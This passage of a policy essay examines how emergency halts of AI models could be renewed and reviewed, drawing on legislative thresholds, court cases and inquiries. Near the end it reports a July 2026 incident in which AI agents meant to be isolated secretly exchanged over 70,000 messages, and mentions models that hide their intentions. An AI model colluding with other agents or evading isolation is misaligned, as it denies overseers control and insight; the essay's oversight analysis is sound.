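After years of emergency rule under apartheid, South Africa adopted a constitution in 1996 that raises the approval threshold once (section 37). A state of emergency lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority of the Assembly's members, and every later one needs at least 60% of them. Each extension can last up to three months. Ackerman called this a breakthrough but thought a single increase was too weak, because the governing African National Congress then held 266 of the 400 seats and could have renewed an emergency indefinitely by itself.

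By 2020 the ANC had 230 seats, ten short of 60%. If the government had declared a state of emergency over the coronavirus in mid-March, ANC members alone could have extended it until early July. Any further extension would have needed opposition votes.

On 15 March 2020 South Africa's government instead declared a national state of disaster under a different law, the Disaster Management Act of 2002. A state of disaster lasts three months, and a minister can then extend it a month at a time by publishing a notice, without any vote in parliament. Ministers kept extending this one until April 2022 and used it to impose a lockdown, a curfew and, for some months, bans on selling alcohol and tobacco.

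The government had a legitimate reason for this choice. A state of emergency allows it to suspend many constitutional rights, whereas under the disaster act those rights remained in force and courts could test each regulation against them. In December 2020 the High Court in Cape Town ruled the tobacco ban invalid, though the government had already lifted it in August. The Freedom Front Plus, an opposition party, challenged the use of the disaster act in court and lost. It is hard to tell whether ministers also wanted to avoid the 60% vote, but they restricted daily life for two years under a power with no rising approval threshold.

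Officials could avoid a rising threshold in H.R. 9917 as long as they could use export controls instead. The threshold should therefore depend on what an order does, such as keeping a named system offline for more than thirty days, whichever statute officials cite.

### The arithmetic of a rising threshold

Suppose 100 people vote on renewing a halt, and each votes yes with probability p, independently of the others. The number of yes votes will average 100p, with a standard deviation of √(100p(1 − p)). If p is 0.65, the average is 65 votes and the standard deviation is about 4.8, so 60 votes is one standard deviation below the average and 80 is about three above it. The chances of reaching each threshold are:

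| Chance that each voter backs renewal | At least 60 votes | At least 70 votes | At least 80 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 87% | 17% | 0.08% |
| 78% | Over 99.9% | 98% | 37% |
| 85% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 93% |

If voters decide independently, the escalator works as Ackerman intends. A halt with moderate support will probably pass a 60% threshold and fail a 70% one, while a halt with very broad support can continue.

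But the last step, an 80% threshold, applies again at every later renewal. If 85% of voters are inclined to renew and they decide afresh every two months, each vote has about a 93% chance of passing, and the chance of winning six in a row is about 66%. Chance alone would end such a halt within a year about one time in three.

Small bodies are also much less reliable. A panel of ten needs eight votes to reach 80%. If each member backs renewal with probability 0.85, the panel renews 82% of the time, and at 0.65 it still renews 26% of the time. A body of 100 would renew 93% of the time in the first case and almost never in the second. A percentage threshold that suits a parliament may therefore be wrong for a committee.

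The assumption of independence fails when parties vote as blocs. Suppose a governing party has 55 seats, an opposition party has 45, and all members vote as their leaders direct. The government can pass the first renewal alone. At 60% it needs the opposition, so the opposition's leaders decide whether the halt continues. Raising the threshold to 70% and then 80% makes no further difference, because the opposition delivers either all its votes or none.

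With more parties, the later steps matter again. If the government has 55 of 100 seats and two other parties have 30 and 15, the government can reach 60 or 70 votes with either party, but it needs the larger one to reach 80. Ackerman expects something like this in Europe, where legislators have less freedom than in America but parliaments have more parties.

A supermajority requirement also protects no one if one party can meet it alone. When Ackerman wrote, Hungary required two-thirds of parliament to declare an emergency. The Hungarian party Fidesz later used an overwhelming supermajority to reshape the constitutional system, as Rogers and Bisarya note in *Constitutional Design After Backsliding*. They treat supermajorities as an imperfect proxy for consensus and look for other ways to involve the opposition.

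### Does the escalator suit AI halts?

Ackerman's argument about the growing harm of detention applies only partly to AI. During a long halt, a company can lose customers and staff, and users may lose a service they depend on, but nobody is imprisoned. The risk that officials will come to treat the halt as normal is much the same as with detention.

The need for a halt may also fall more slowly than the need for emergency detention. After an attack, the police gradually find out who was involved, and the public calms down. A model's fault stays until someone repairs it, and the danger can increase in the meantime. If hospitals and banks have connected more of their systems to AI agents since the halt began, restarting a faulty agent after six months could do more damage than after one month. A threshold that rises on a fixed schedule makes the halt harder to renew even if the danger has grown.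 It works well only if voters learn more about the danger between votes, so that support for a justified halt rises along with the threshold.

Voters may not learn much, because the developer holds most of the evidence and wants its system running again. Suppose each of 100 voters would independently back renewal with probability 0.85 after an accurate account of the tests, and a misleading report lowers this to 0.65. The chance of reaching 80 votes falls from 93% to less than 0.1%, while the chance of a simple majority stays above 99%. A developer can exploit a high threshold because small changes in what voters believe can greatly affect the outcome. A regulator that wants to keep its order in force has a similar reason to exaggerate the danger.

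Ackerman saw that the escalator would give governments more reason to hide embarrassing facts. He would therefore give opposition parties the majority of seats on the committees that oversee an emergency, and give those committees complete and immediate access to documents. The opposition would nominate three candidates for each chair, and the legislative majority would pick the one it found least offensive. The committees would report to the legislature before each vote, in secret if necessary.

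Minow is sceptical that this would work. Journalists and the officials who leaked to them, rather than congressional committees, revealed the secret prisons and domestic surveillance of the years after 2001. Members of the opposition are also not necessarily good investigators. When the surveillance came out, some Democrats offered little resistance, and the Republican senator Arlen Specter was at least as critical as they were. A committee on an AI halt would need its own technical staff and the right to run tests on the halted system, because it could not settle much from the developer's documents.

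A high threshold also makes each vote against renewal more valuable to the halted company. If a halt costs the company $10 million a day, defeating a two-month renewal is worth about $600 million to it. Under a simple majority rule, it needs 50 of 100 votes to block renewal, so each is worth $12 million. At an 80% threshold it needs only 21, so each is worth nearly $29 million. Bribery is illegal, but the company can lawfully promise a new data centre in a legislator's district. A small party whose votes the government needs for renewal can also demand something unrelated in return. The company may know this when it decides whether to spend money on repairs or lobbying.

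The consequences of a minority veto depend on what happens after a failed vote. If the system restarts without conditions, the 21 can put an unsafe model back into service. If the operator must still meet restart conditions, as the owners of the Limetree Bay refinery did after the emergency order lapsed, the 21 can end the official's emergency power but cannot force an unsafe restart. An escalating threshold is far easier to defend when such conditions apply, and hard to defend without them if the system could cause a catastrophe.

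### Other ways to make renewal harder

A longer halt could require more senior approval instead of more votes, as in the government AI project that Hastings-Woodhouse imagines. If the project's compliance and risk teams found the threat credible after the first hour, the question would go to the board and a senior official in the executive branch within several more hours. If nobody lower down could resolve it, the board would decide.

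Requiring approval from a higher level of authority at each renewal is fast enough for an emergency and makes clear who is responsible at each stage. It also gives no minority the power to demand concessions for its votes. But the approvers may all share an interest in restarting the system, and the process reaches the highest level within a few hours. Once the board has extended a pause, the next extension is no harder to approve.

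Hastings-Woodhouse also uses supermajorities in the opposite way from Ackerman. At set checkpoints, such as before the project first uses a new model internally, its developers would have to present a safety case and win the approval of a supermajority of the board to continue. A minority of the board could therefore keep a model from advancing, whereas a minority of Ackerman's legislature could end an emergency. Ackerman worries more about a government that never gives back its powers, and Hastings-Woodhouse about a model that escapes human control for good, so each requires a supermajority for the decision that risks that outcome. For less risky decisions that the board could later reverse, she would accept a simple majority.

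A law could also demand stronger evidence at each renewal. For the first renewal, an official might only have to show credible signs of danger. For the second, an independent laboratory would have to reproduce the fault. For the third, the official would have to show that no narrower measure, such as blocking one capability, would be enough. In June 2026, a rule like this would have required the Commerce Department to test whether the jailbreak gave access to anything dangerous before extending its order beyond the first period.

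A rising burden of proof ties the length of a halt to what investigators have found, and nobody can trade votes over it. But a rule that required officials to prove that an accident was likely would end many halts worth keeping, since a small chance of a very large loss can justify a halt. It would be better to require better evidence at each renewal, judged by who produced it, whether others have repeated it, and whether the developer has had a chance to answer it.

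Each renewal could also require the agreement of one more independent body, for instance the regulator alone at first, then a second agency, then a court. Suppose each body approves 90% of justified renewals and 40% of unjustified ones, and they judge independently. Requiring all three approvals would let through only about 6% of unjustified renewals, but it would also let through only 73% of justified ones, wrongly ending more than a quarter of the halts that should continue. If all three bodies rely on the regulator's report, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the second and third approvals will add little.

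Finally, the threshold could rise to two-thirds and stay there. In a large body, this cap loses little of the escalator's effect. If each of 100 voters backs renewal with probability 0.65, the chance of reaching 67 votes is about 38%, and the chance of doing so three times in a row is about 5.5%. If that probability is 0.85, renewal almost never fails by chance, even over a year. The cap therefore ends halts with moderate support within a few renewal votes, as Ackerman wanted, without the one-in-three risk of ending a very popular halt by accident. Blocking a renewal also takes 34 voters instead of 21. The cap does not help if the votes belong to two disciplined parties, because the opposition still decides whether the halt is renewed.

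Rogers and Bisarya look for rules that let the opposition constrain the majority without giving it a veto. In Sweden, ten members of parliament can force a twelve-month pause on a bill that affects certain fundamental rights. For an AI halt, a rule might let 20 out of 100 voters demand an independent test, publication of the evidence or a prompt court hearing while the halt continued. These voters could expose a bad halt but could not restart a dangerous system, so a company would have less to gain from winning them over.

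### Who should vote

Requiring a company's directors to reach a larger majority each time they extend their own halt would strengthen their bias towards restarting. Companies should instead make restarting harder to approve than extending the halt. An engineer's stop might last a day unless the head of safety ends it sooner, and a longer one might need the chief executive's approval. Restarting a high-risk system might need two-thirds of the board and the consent of a safety committee whose pay does not depend on sales. When a regulator has ordered the halt, the company should present its evidence but have no vote.

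In a state, the main candidates for approving renewals are the legislature and an expert panel. A legislature has the authority to weigh safety against economic loss, and its size makes the result of a vote depend less on chance. But it votes along party lines, and few members could judge a dispute about a model's test results. It also has no time for small cases such as the wholesaler's purchasing agent, where approval from one senior official who did not issue the original order is enough.

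A panel can examine the evidence thoroughly. But if it has only about ten members, a rising percentage threshold will produce erratic results, and a developer or minister can sway a majority more easily than in a legislature. For a widely used model, the panel could report what the tests show and the legislature could vote on whether the results justify continuing the halt. Ackerman's proposed method for choosing a committee chair could also help in selecting the panel. For example, the developer could nominate three independent experts and the regulator could choose one of them.

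Under Ackerman's timetable, the order against Anthropic on 12 June 2026 would have needed a simple majority in Congress by 19 June if Congress was sitting. The first vote at 60% would not have come until the middle of August, about six weeks after the models were back online. The escalator would have added one useful debate, but its rising percentages matter only for halts that last several months.

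In a treaty body, the voters are governments, many of which have a commercial stake in whether the system restarts. If renewal required 80% of the votes in a body of forty countries, nine could defeat it, so a powerful state would need to persuade only eight others. Weighted voting can make a renewal even easier to block. At the International Monetary Fund, where votes depend largely on countries' financial contributions, the most important decisions need 85% of the votes. The United States has about 16.5% and can block those decisions by itself.

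A treaty could instead count two groups separately, much as the Council of the European Union usually requires both 55% of member states and states with 65% of the population. If five of the forty countries host the leading developers, a renewal might need votes from three of those five and a majority of the other 35. No single host country could end a halt, and the countries without a leading developer could not extend one on their own. Later renewals could require four host countries and then all five, though requiring all five would give each a veto.

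## Reviewing a halt that keeps being renewed

A halt can be renewed repeatedly without anyone checking the facts, even if it has an expiry date and a rising renewal threshold. An official can sign the same order every few weeks for the same reasons, and a legislature can approve it out of habit or fear. Compulsory review by someone who did not issue the order is meant to catch such renewals.

### How renewal becomes routine

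The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 contains something like a compulsory review. Besides the president's yearly renewal notice, it requires each house of Congress to meet every six months and consider a vote on ending the emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) describes a fast procedure that lets a simple majority reach a final vote. But nothing happens if Congress ignores the six-month rule, and neither chamber voted on ending an emergency until 2019. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the federal government watchdog POGO, reports that more than 40 emergencies were in force by 2024.

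The Supreme Court also weakened the vote. The act originally let the two houses end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) concerned a similar device in immigration law, which the House had used to overturn an official decision to let Jagdish Chadha, a former student, stay in the country. The Court ruled that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president. Since 1985 the act (50 U.S.C. § 1622) has therefore required a joint resolution, which the president can veto. If every member votes and the president objects, ending an emergency now takes 290 representatives and 67 senators instead of 218 and 51.

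In February 2026 the U.S. House of Representatives passed *H. J. Res. 72* (2026), a resolution to end an emergency that President Trump had declared a year earlier. Under the 1976 rules, the Senate's agreement would have been enough to end it. A draft House bill, the *ARTICLE ONE Act* (2026), would reverse the default by making an emergency lapse unless Congress passed a law to renew it. That would be compatible with *Chadha*, because the renewal would be an ordinary law. Under *Chadha*, an American law on AI halts could not let a congressional committee lift a halt by itself. It would have to give that power to a court or to a body within the executive branch.

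The French government declared a state of emergency on the night of the Paris attacks in November 2015, and parliament voted six times to extend it.

| Date of the law | Extended to | Vote in the National Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2015 | February 2016 | 551 to 6 |
| 19 February 2016 | May 2016 | 212 to 31 |
| 20 May 2016 | July 2016 | 46 to 20 |
| 21 July 2016 | January 2017 | 489 to 26 |
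| 19 December 2016 | July 2017 | 288 to 32 |
| 11 July 2017 | November 2017 | 137 to 13 |

The government's reasons changed from one extension to the next. In May 2016 it cited the European football championship and the Tour de France. President Hollande announced on 14 July that the emergency would end that month, and a few hours later an attacker in Nice killed 86 people. In December the government cited the coming elections, and in July 2017 it wanted time to pass a permanent law. Most of these reasons were sensible, but a large country always has an important event in the next few months. A regulator could likewise extend an AI halt before an election, then before a holiday, then before a rival's product launch.

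Jean-Jacques Urvoas, who led the National Assembly's monitoring of the emergency, said in January 2016 that most of the emergency's benefit was already in the past. Parliament still extended it five more times. His committee could investigate and report on the emergency but could not end or narrow it.

A French law of December 2016 also required the interior minister to get permission from a judge of the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, to keep someone under house arrest for more than a year. The Constitutional Council struck this rule down in March 2017, because the same court might later have to decide whether the house arrest was lawful. For the same reason, whoever approves the renewal of an AI halt should not also hear the company's appeal against it.

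### Re-issue on the same facts

In November 1973 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suspended trading in the shares of Canadian Javelin, a company it suspected of issuing misleading press releases. The law let the SEC do this without a hearing "for a period not exceeding ten days". The SEC issued one ten-day order after another until January 1975. In April it started again because Canadian police were investigating possible manipulation of the share price. It then issued 37 orders in a row, ending in May 1976.

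Samuel Sloan, who owned 13 of the shares, sued and argued the case himself. The SEC argued that the ten-day limit applied to each order, not to the series, and that it decided afresh each time whether the public interest required a suspension. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the SEC in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978). The majority read ten days as the maximum for "any single set of circumstances". The SEC could suspend trading again if it discovered a second, unrelated scheme. Otherwise it had to use its slower powers, such as suspending a company's registration for up to a year after a hearing.

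The SEC's lawyer offered three reasons for the second series. The majority doubted that all three were independent, and pointed out that even three good reasons would leave 34 orders unexplained. The lawyer had also conceded to the U.S. Supreme Court that 36 suspensions in a row might be an abuse of discretion. In a separate opinion, Justice Blackmun was less sure that the law ruled out every repeat, since Congress had known about the practice for years and seemed to accept it. A drafter who wants to prevent re-issue should therefore forbid it explicitly.

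The case also shows that the shorter an automatically expiring order is, the less chance anyone has to challenge it before it ends. No suspension was in force by the time the courts ruled, and the SEC argued that the dispute might be over. The Supreme Court heard it anyway, under a rule for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review", but its decision came two years after the last order.

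A strict ban on re-issue would be risky for AI, because a fault can still be there after ten days. A safer rule would treat a new order on the same facts as a renewal, so it counts towards the next vote and the next review. Deciding when the facts are the same is harder. Suppose a regulator halts a model over a jailbreak, the developer blocks it, and a week later someone finds a variant that gets past the new safeguard. The variant is new evidence because it shows that the repair didn't work, but a second report of the original jailbreak would not be. The rule could require the regulator to name something it learned after the previous order that would justify a halt by itself. The count should also follow the underlying model, or an official could restart it by halting the same weights under another product name.

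### Seven orders for one coal plant

The US Department of Energy is repeatedly renewing emergency orders, as the SEC did, but under a law that permits it. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the department order a power plant to run in an emergency. This is the opposite of a halt, but it raises the same problem of renewal. The National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* reports that the department issued 21 of these orders between 1977 and 2024, each for a short crisis such as a hurricane or a heatwave, and 61 in the last two years. An order that may conflict with environmental law expires after 90 days at most, but the U.S. Code lets the department "renew or reissue" it as often as it considers necessary, so Sloan's argument would fail here.

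The J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan was due to close on 31 May 2025. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had arranged replacement supplies, and the state regulator and the regional grid operator had approved the plan. Eight days before the planned closure, the US Department of Energy ordered the plant to stay available for 90 days. It has since issued six more orders, and the latest runs until 12 February 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027*.

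Three states and a group of environmental organisations challenged the first order. They first had to ask the department to reconsider. It did not respond by the deadline, which counted as a refusal, so they went to court. In *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, annulled the order on 11 September 2026. It held that section 202(c) covers only a risk of substantial harm that requires immediate action by the department rather than the states. The department had warned of possible shortages in summer 2025, but the report it relied on also found that the region had adequate resources for normal peak demand.

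The decision came 476 days after the department issued the order and more than a year after the order expired. By then the sixth order was in force, and the ruling did not formally cover it. Common Dreams' *Federal Appellate Court Kills Trump Bid to Keep 'Old, Expensive, and Dirty'* reported that Consumers Energy kept complying with the sixth order. The department issued the seventh order on 13 November while it was asking the court to reconsider. CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open* described the new order as defiance. The court refused to reconsider on 4 December, according to Goldberg (2026), in *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order*.

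The department's internal review was slow too. The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) answered objections to the second order two months after that order expired. Michigan has also had to file new challenges to later orders. Walton's *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (2026) reports that the owner had spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open by November 2026. The department doesn't pay these costs, so it has little financial reason to stop renewing the orders.

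The sixth order, the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-39* (2026), suggests what a proper reviewer would have asked. Its first justification is still a forecast for the summer of 2025, but it also cites newer evidence, including a January 2026 storm during which the grid operator declared an energy emergency in part of the region. The department can reasonably add that a retired coal plant is slow and expensive to reopen, so a mistaken closure would be hard to correct.

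Another of its arguments is much weaker. The department cites the plant's "consistent generation" from January to May 2026 as a sign that the region needs it, but according to the order's figures, the plant produced about 28% of what it could have produced at full power. A mostly idle plant can still be worth keeping for a few critical days, but a reviewer then needs to know whether the region would have lost power on those days without it, and monthly totals don't show that.

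### An inquiry after the emergency

Canada's Emergencies Act requires an inquiry after every emergency. The government declared an emergency on 14 February 2022, after truckers and other protesters opposed to pandemic rules had blocked central Ottawa for more than two weeks and closed several border crossings. The House of Commons approved the declaration by 185 votes to 151, and the government revoked it after nine days.

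The act gave the government 60 days to start an inquiry and required a report to parliament within 360 days of the emergency's end. Paul Rouleau, an appeal judge, heard more than 70 witnesses, including the prime minister, in six weeks of public hearings. He reported on 17 February 2023, a few days before the deadline. He reluctantly concluded that the government had met the legal standard for declaring an emergency.

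The government had chosen Rouleau, written his terms of reference and refused to show him the legal advice it had relied on. In January 2024 a federal judge reached the opposite conclusion, ruling that the declaration had been unreasonable. An appeal court upheld that ruling two years later. Rouleau may still have been right, because the standard is vague enough for careful people to disagree about the same events. But the disagreement is a good reason to let a court check a reviewer's legal conclusions.

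An inquiry of this kind can examine an emergency that ends too soon for any other review, although it cannot shorten one. Anthropic's models were offline for nineteen days in June 2026. No independent reviewer has since been required to establish whether the jailbreak gave access to anything dangerous. An automatic inquiry would have settled that question before the next dispute.

### Comparisons across countries

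In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode while a state of emergency was in force. This is a relative increase, so if 4% of democracies began to erode in an ordinary year, 7% of those under an emergency would.

It is hard to tell how much of this the emergencies caused. A leader who already intends to weaken the courts and the press has a reason to declare an emergency, and an uprising or a war can cause both an emergency and a decline. Statistical controls can account for a recorded war better than for a leader's intentions.

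Bjørnskov and Voigt found that stronger emergency powers were linked to more deaths in natural disasters, even after accounting for how severe each disaster was. They also found that basic rights suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. They had not expected the result on deaths, and think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. But countries with weak institutions may both give their leaders more power and cope badly with disasters.

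Neither study compares emergencies with and without compulsory review, so the case for review depends mostly on the individual histories. Halting software is also a much smaller step than suspending civil rights, so the effects on democracy may not carry over to AI.

### How a compulsory review could work

A review that starts only on request favours companies with large legal departments, so the law should make reviews automatic. If each halt order lasts 14 days, evidence may still be coming in when the first order expires, so a senior official acting alone could approve the first renewal. That renewal would also start a review.

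| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The official issues the order, and the company preserves the weights and logs |
| 14 | The official renews the order, which starts the review |
| 17 | The official and the company hand over their evidence |
| 28 | The official may renew once more while the review continues |
| 35 | The reviewers give their decision |
| 42 | The order ends unless the reviewers have approved a further renewal |

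The law should count days as well as renewals, because otherwise an official could avoid a review by issuing one very long order. It should add up all the days a model has been halted under any statute in the past year, so that re-issuing an order would not restart the count.

The reviewers must be independent of the official who issued the order. Under H.R. 9917, by contrast, a company first takes its objection to that same official. A government could appoint a list of judges and technical experts for fixed terms before any emergency, and draw three by lot for each case. Anyone with money in the developer or its competitors would have to stand aside. For a small system like the wholesaler's purchasing agent, one inspector from another office could review the halt in a day or two.

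The official should have to hand over the whole file, including evidence against the halt. Reviewers would also need the power to question witnesses under oath and order tests. If either side withholds something, reviewers could assume it would have hurt that side's case.

Reviewers should be able to narrow a halt or attach conditions to it, as well as approve or end it. If they find that the model is dangerous only when it can run code, they could limit the order to that use. They could also approve two more weeks on condition that the regulator carries out a particular test. At the least, they should ask whether a well-informed official would issue the order today, even if it was reasonable on the first night.

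The most disputed power is ending a halt against the regulator's wishes. A panel that nobody elected could put a dangerous model back into service, and the regulator would take much of the blame. But if the panel can only advise, officials can ignore it, as French governments could ignore Urvoas. One compromise is to have the panel's decision to end a halt take effect after five days, so that the regulator has time to ask a court to block it. The operator would still have to meet the restart conditions.

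The law must also specify what happens if the reviewers miss their deadline. The consequence should depend on who caused the delay, because the regulator would gain by delaying its evidence if the halt always continued, and the developer would gain by delaying if it always ended. When the regulator is late with its file, the order should lapse, leaving the restart conditions in force. When the developer is late, the deadline should be extended by the same number of days. If the reviewers themselves are slow, they could have one extra week, after which a judge would decide on the evidence available.

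A review of this kind is cheap compared with halting a widely used model. If the halt costs $10 million a day and the review costs $5 million, the review pays for itself by ending a needless halt half a day sooner.

### Signs that a review is failing

Reasons copied from one renewal to the next are the easiest sign to spot, but they are not proof, because a fault that nobody has repaired is still a good reason after three months and an official may describe it in the same words. The dates of the evidence are more informative. POGO wants the president to report to Congress at each renewal on the actions of the past year and on how long the emergency is likely to last. For an AI halt, the rules could also require the official to list everything the regulator has learned since the last renewal. Two empty lists in a row would suggest that nobody is investigating.

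Reviewers should also be suspicious of evidence that the halt itself produces, as with the Campbell plant's output. A model that is switched off causes no harm whether or not it was dangerous, so a regulator's report that it has caused none since the order began does not show that the halt was needed.

A reviewer who always agrees with the regulator may add nothing. Suppose half of the halts that reach a review are justified. Reviewers who run their own tests approve 90% of the justified halts and 20% of the unjustified ones, so a halt they approve has about an 82% chance of being justified. Reviewers who only read the regulator's file approve 95% of the justified halts and 85% of the unjustified ones, so their approval raises the chance from 50% to only about 53%. The public can't tell the two kinds of approval apart. A legislature could test its reviewers by occasionally giving them a past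 case in which the regulator turned out to be wrong, with the names removed.

Officials can also weaken a review by choosing who conducts it, as Canada's government did, or by leaving posts on the panel empty. Reviews that regularly finish after the order has expired protect nobody. Publishing each review's start and end dates would expose these delays without revealing any secrets.

### What a reviewer of an AI halt would need

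A reviewer must be able to run the halted model, so the halt order should allow tests in an isolated environment from the first day. For the wholesaler's agent, an inspector could build a copy of the warehouse records with no connection to real suppliers, feed in the sales figures from the night of the fault, and see whether the agent again orders a hundred times too much. The inspector could repeat the test after the repair.

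In a dispute about a jailbreak, the reviewer needs versions of the model with and without its safeguards to make the kind of comparison thezvi proposed for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If the worry is that a model hides its intentions, its answers are poor evidence. The reviewer would then also need to study its internal activity and its behavior in ordinary use, which takes longer and gives less certain results.

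Logs matter because a developer's first account may be wrong even if it is honest. The first account of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face described a single system that had strayed while pursuing the goal of its test. Five weeks later, OpenAI's technical report and a separate investigation by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, replaced that account. According to Perez, the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board of their own. A reviewer who relied on the first account would have looked for a fault in one agent and might have approved a repair that left the message board open.

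That investigation took longer than the three weeks in the timetable above. In a case this complicated, reviewers may have to report what they know by the deadline and approve a short renewal of the halt while they finish. They will probably need AI tools to search the logs. A tool from the developer under review might miss the same things the halted model does, so the reviewers should use one from another company and read a random sample of the messages themselves.

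Few people outside the largest developers understand these systems well, and many of those few have worked for one of these companies or hope to. Perez proposes giving regulators and independent evaluators a legal right to the evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive suggested placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and the heads of three competitors supported the plan the same day. Evaluators who already know a company's systems could start a review within hours, but a company that chooses them or can end their access has some influence over what they report. The review body could choose the experts instead, and a levy on all large developers could pay for them.

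### Secrets and closed hearings

A review may spread the information the halt is meant to contain. If officials stopped a model because of a jailbreak, the evidence includes instructions for using it. If the model can help people make a biological weapon, the test results may themselves be dangerous. A government may also have learned of the danger from a spy whose life depends on secrecy.

Courts deal with similar problems by closing the hearing. Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission, created in 1997, hears secret evidence about people the government wants to deport on national security grounds. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, argues for the person in the closed part of the hearing, but normally cannot discuss the case with that person after seeing the secret evidence. In 2009, in a case about restrictions on terrorism suspects, Britain's highest court ruled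 that the government must tell suspects at least enough about the allegations for them to give their advocate useful instructions.

The developer of a halted model needs to know more than that, because it has to repair the fault. Often the dangerous details concern its own product, and its engineers already know them. The government can describe the jailbreak while keeping its source secret, so a special advocate would be needed only for the evidence about the source.

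More people would still know the secret, but the added risk is often small. Suppose each person who knows it has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. If 50 engineers and officials know it, the chance of a leak is about 39%. Adding three reviewers and four assistants would raise that to about 44%. Even this increase may be too much for the most dangerous material, so the reviewers could work on the government's secure computers and take no copies away.

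A closed hearing is also easier for the government to dominate. The US court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance heard only from the government and rejected only about a dozen of nearly 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2013. The judges sent some applications back for changes first, so these figures overstate how compliant they were. But in 2015 Congress told the court to appoint outside experts to argue in important cases unless it finds that inappropriate. A closed review of an AI halt should always include someone whose job is to argue against the regulator.

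The reviewers can publish their decision even if the evidence stays secret. Rouleau heard some intelligence officials in private and released a summary of what they told him. For an AI halt, a public summary could give the type of danger, the tests, who ran them and whether the reviewers agreed. The full report, with only the instructions for causing harm left out, could follow once the developer has fixed the fault or after a year, whichever comes first.

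## Ruling out actions that cannot be undone

A ban on irreversible actions forbids permanent steps, such as deleting a model's weights, until someone has checked the evidence. If a reviewer then finds that the halt was a mistake, the model can go back into service. Had officials already deleted every copy, the reviewer could at most award compensation. The ban also creates a security risk, because someone could steal a dangerous model while nobody is allowed to delete it.

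### Why an open choice has value

The economic argument for banning irreversible actions comes from disputes about wilderness. In separate papers in 1974, Arrow and Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and the French economist Claude Henry studied irreversible decisions whose consequences become clearer with time. A government can leave a valley alone and still dam it in ten years, but it cannot get the valley back after building the dam.

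Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument in two periods. Preserving the land brings a benefit of B₁(0) in the first period, and developing it brings B₁(1). The benefits in the second period, B₂(0, θ) and B₂(1, θ), depend on θ, which stands for whatever people learn in between. E means the average over everything they might learn. Preserving the land at first is worth

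V(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}],

because the government can pick the better use once it knows θ. Developing the land at first is worth

V(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)],

because no choice remains. An analyst who forgets that knowledge will improve compares only the average benefits, and so values preservation at

V*(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

The difference, V(0) − V*(0), is the *option value* of preservation. It is never negative, because choosing after seeing the facts is on average at least as good as choosing before. It does not depend on risk aversion.

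The same calculation applies to a halted AI model. Suppose the model has a 0.7 probability of being safe, in which case it is worth 10, in units of $100 million. If it is dangerous, its escape or theft would cost 1,000. An official who had to make a final decision now would choose deleting the model, which is worth 0, over restarting it, which is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −293. But if the official stores the model, has it tested, and restarts it only if it is safe, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7. Deleting the model would lose this option value of 7.

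Option value does not always justify waiting, because acting now may bring benefits in the first period that outweigh it. The example also leaves out the risk that the stored model leaks, which no real storage can eliminate.

A ban on deletion makes sense only together with a duty to investigate, because the argument also depends on someone learning more during the halt. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. Very little information about a halted model arrives unless someone tests it. If nobody runs the tests, the official will face the same choice between −293 and 0 in six months, and will have carried the risk of theft for no benefit.

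### Constitutions that forbid permanent changes

For similar reasons, some constitutions bar amendments during an emergency. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, lists twelve countries with such a rule. Section 169 of Spain's constitution forbids starting an amendment in wartime or during a state of alarm, emergency or siege (La Moncloa, *Part X Constitutional Amendment*).

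While extraordinary measures are in force in Poland, parliament may not change the constitution, the election laws or the statutes on emergencies, according to Article 228 in the Sejm's *Chapter XI Extraordinary Measures*. Minow objects to escalating thresholds because a simple majority could repeal the threshold when the supermajority vote came due. Poland's ban on changing the emergency statutes would answer this objection, since the majority would have to wait until the emergency was over.

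The Venice Commission warns against amending a constitution during an emergency because parliament may not work normally, the opposition may have less of a role, and limits on the press and public meetings make it harder for people to discuss a permanent change. Turkey's constitution does not ban such amendments. In an April 2017 referendum, nine months into the emergency that followed a failed coup, about 51% of Turkish voters approved replacing the parliamentary system with a powerful presidency. The emergency ended in 2018, but the presidency kept its new powers.

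In its opinion on Turkey's emergency decrees, the Venice Commission distinguished general rules from measures against particular people or things. General rules should lapse with the emergency, and permanent ones should go through the ordinary legislature. Individual measures should be provisional wherever possible, but may be irreversible "when the danger may only be averted by an irrevocable action". Five of the commission's members took a stricter view in *Respect for Democracy, Human Rights and the Rule of Law* (Alivizatos, Bílková and colleagues, 2020), writing that emergency measures should not have permanent effects. For AI halts, the opinion's approach is better because deleting a model is an individual measure and may occasionally be the only way to avert a disaster.

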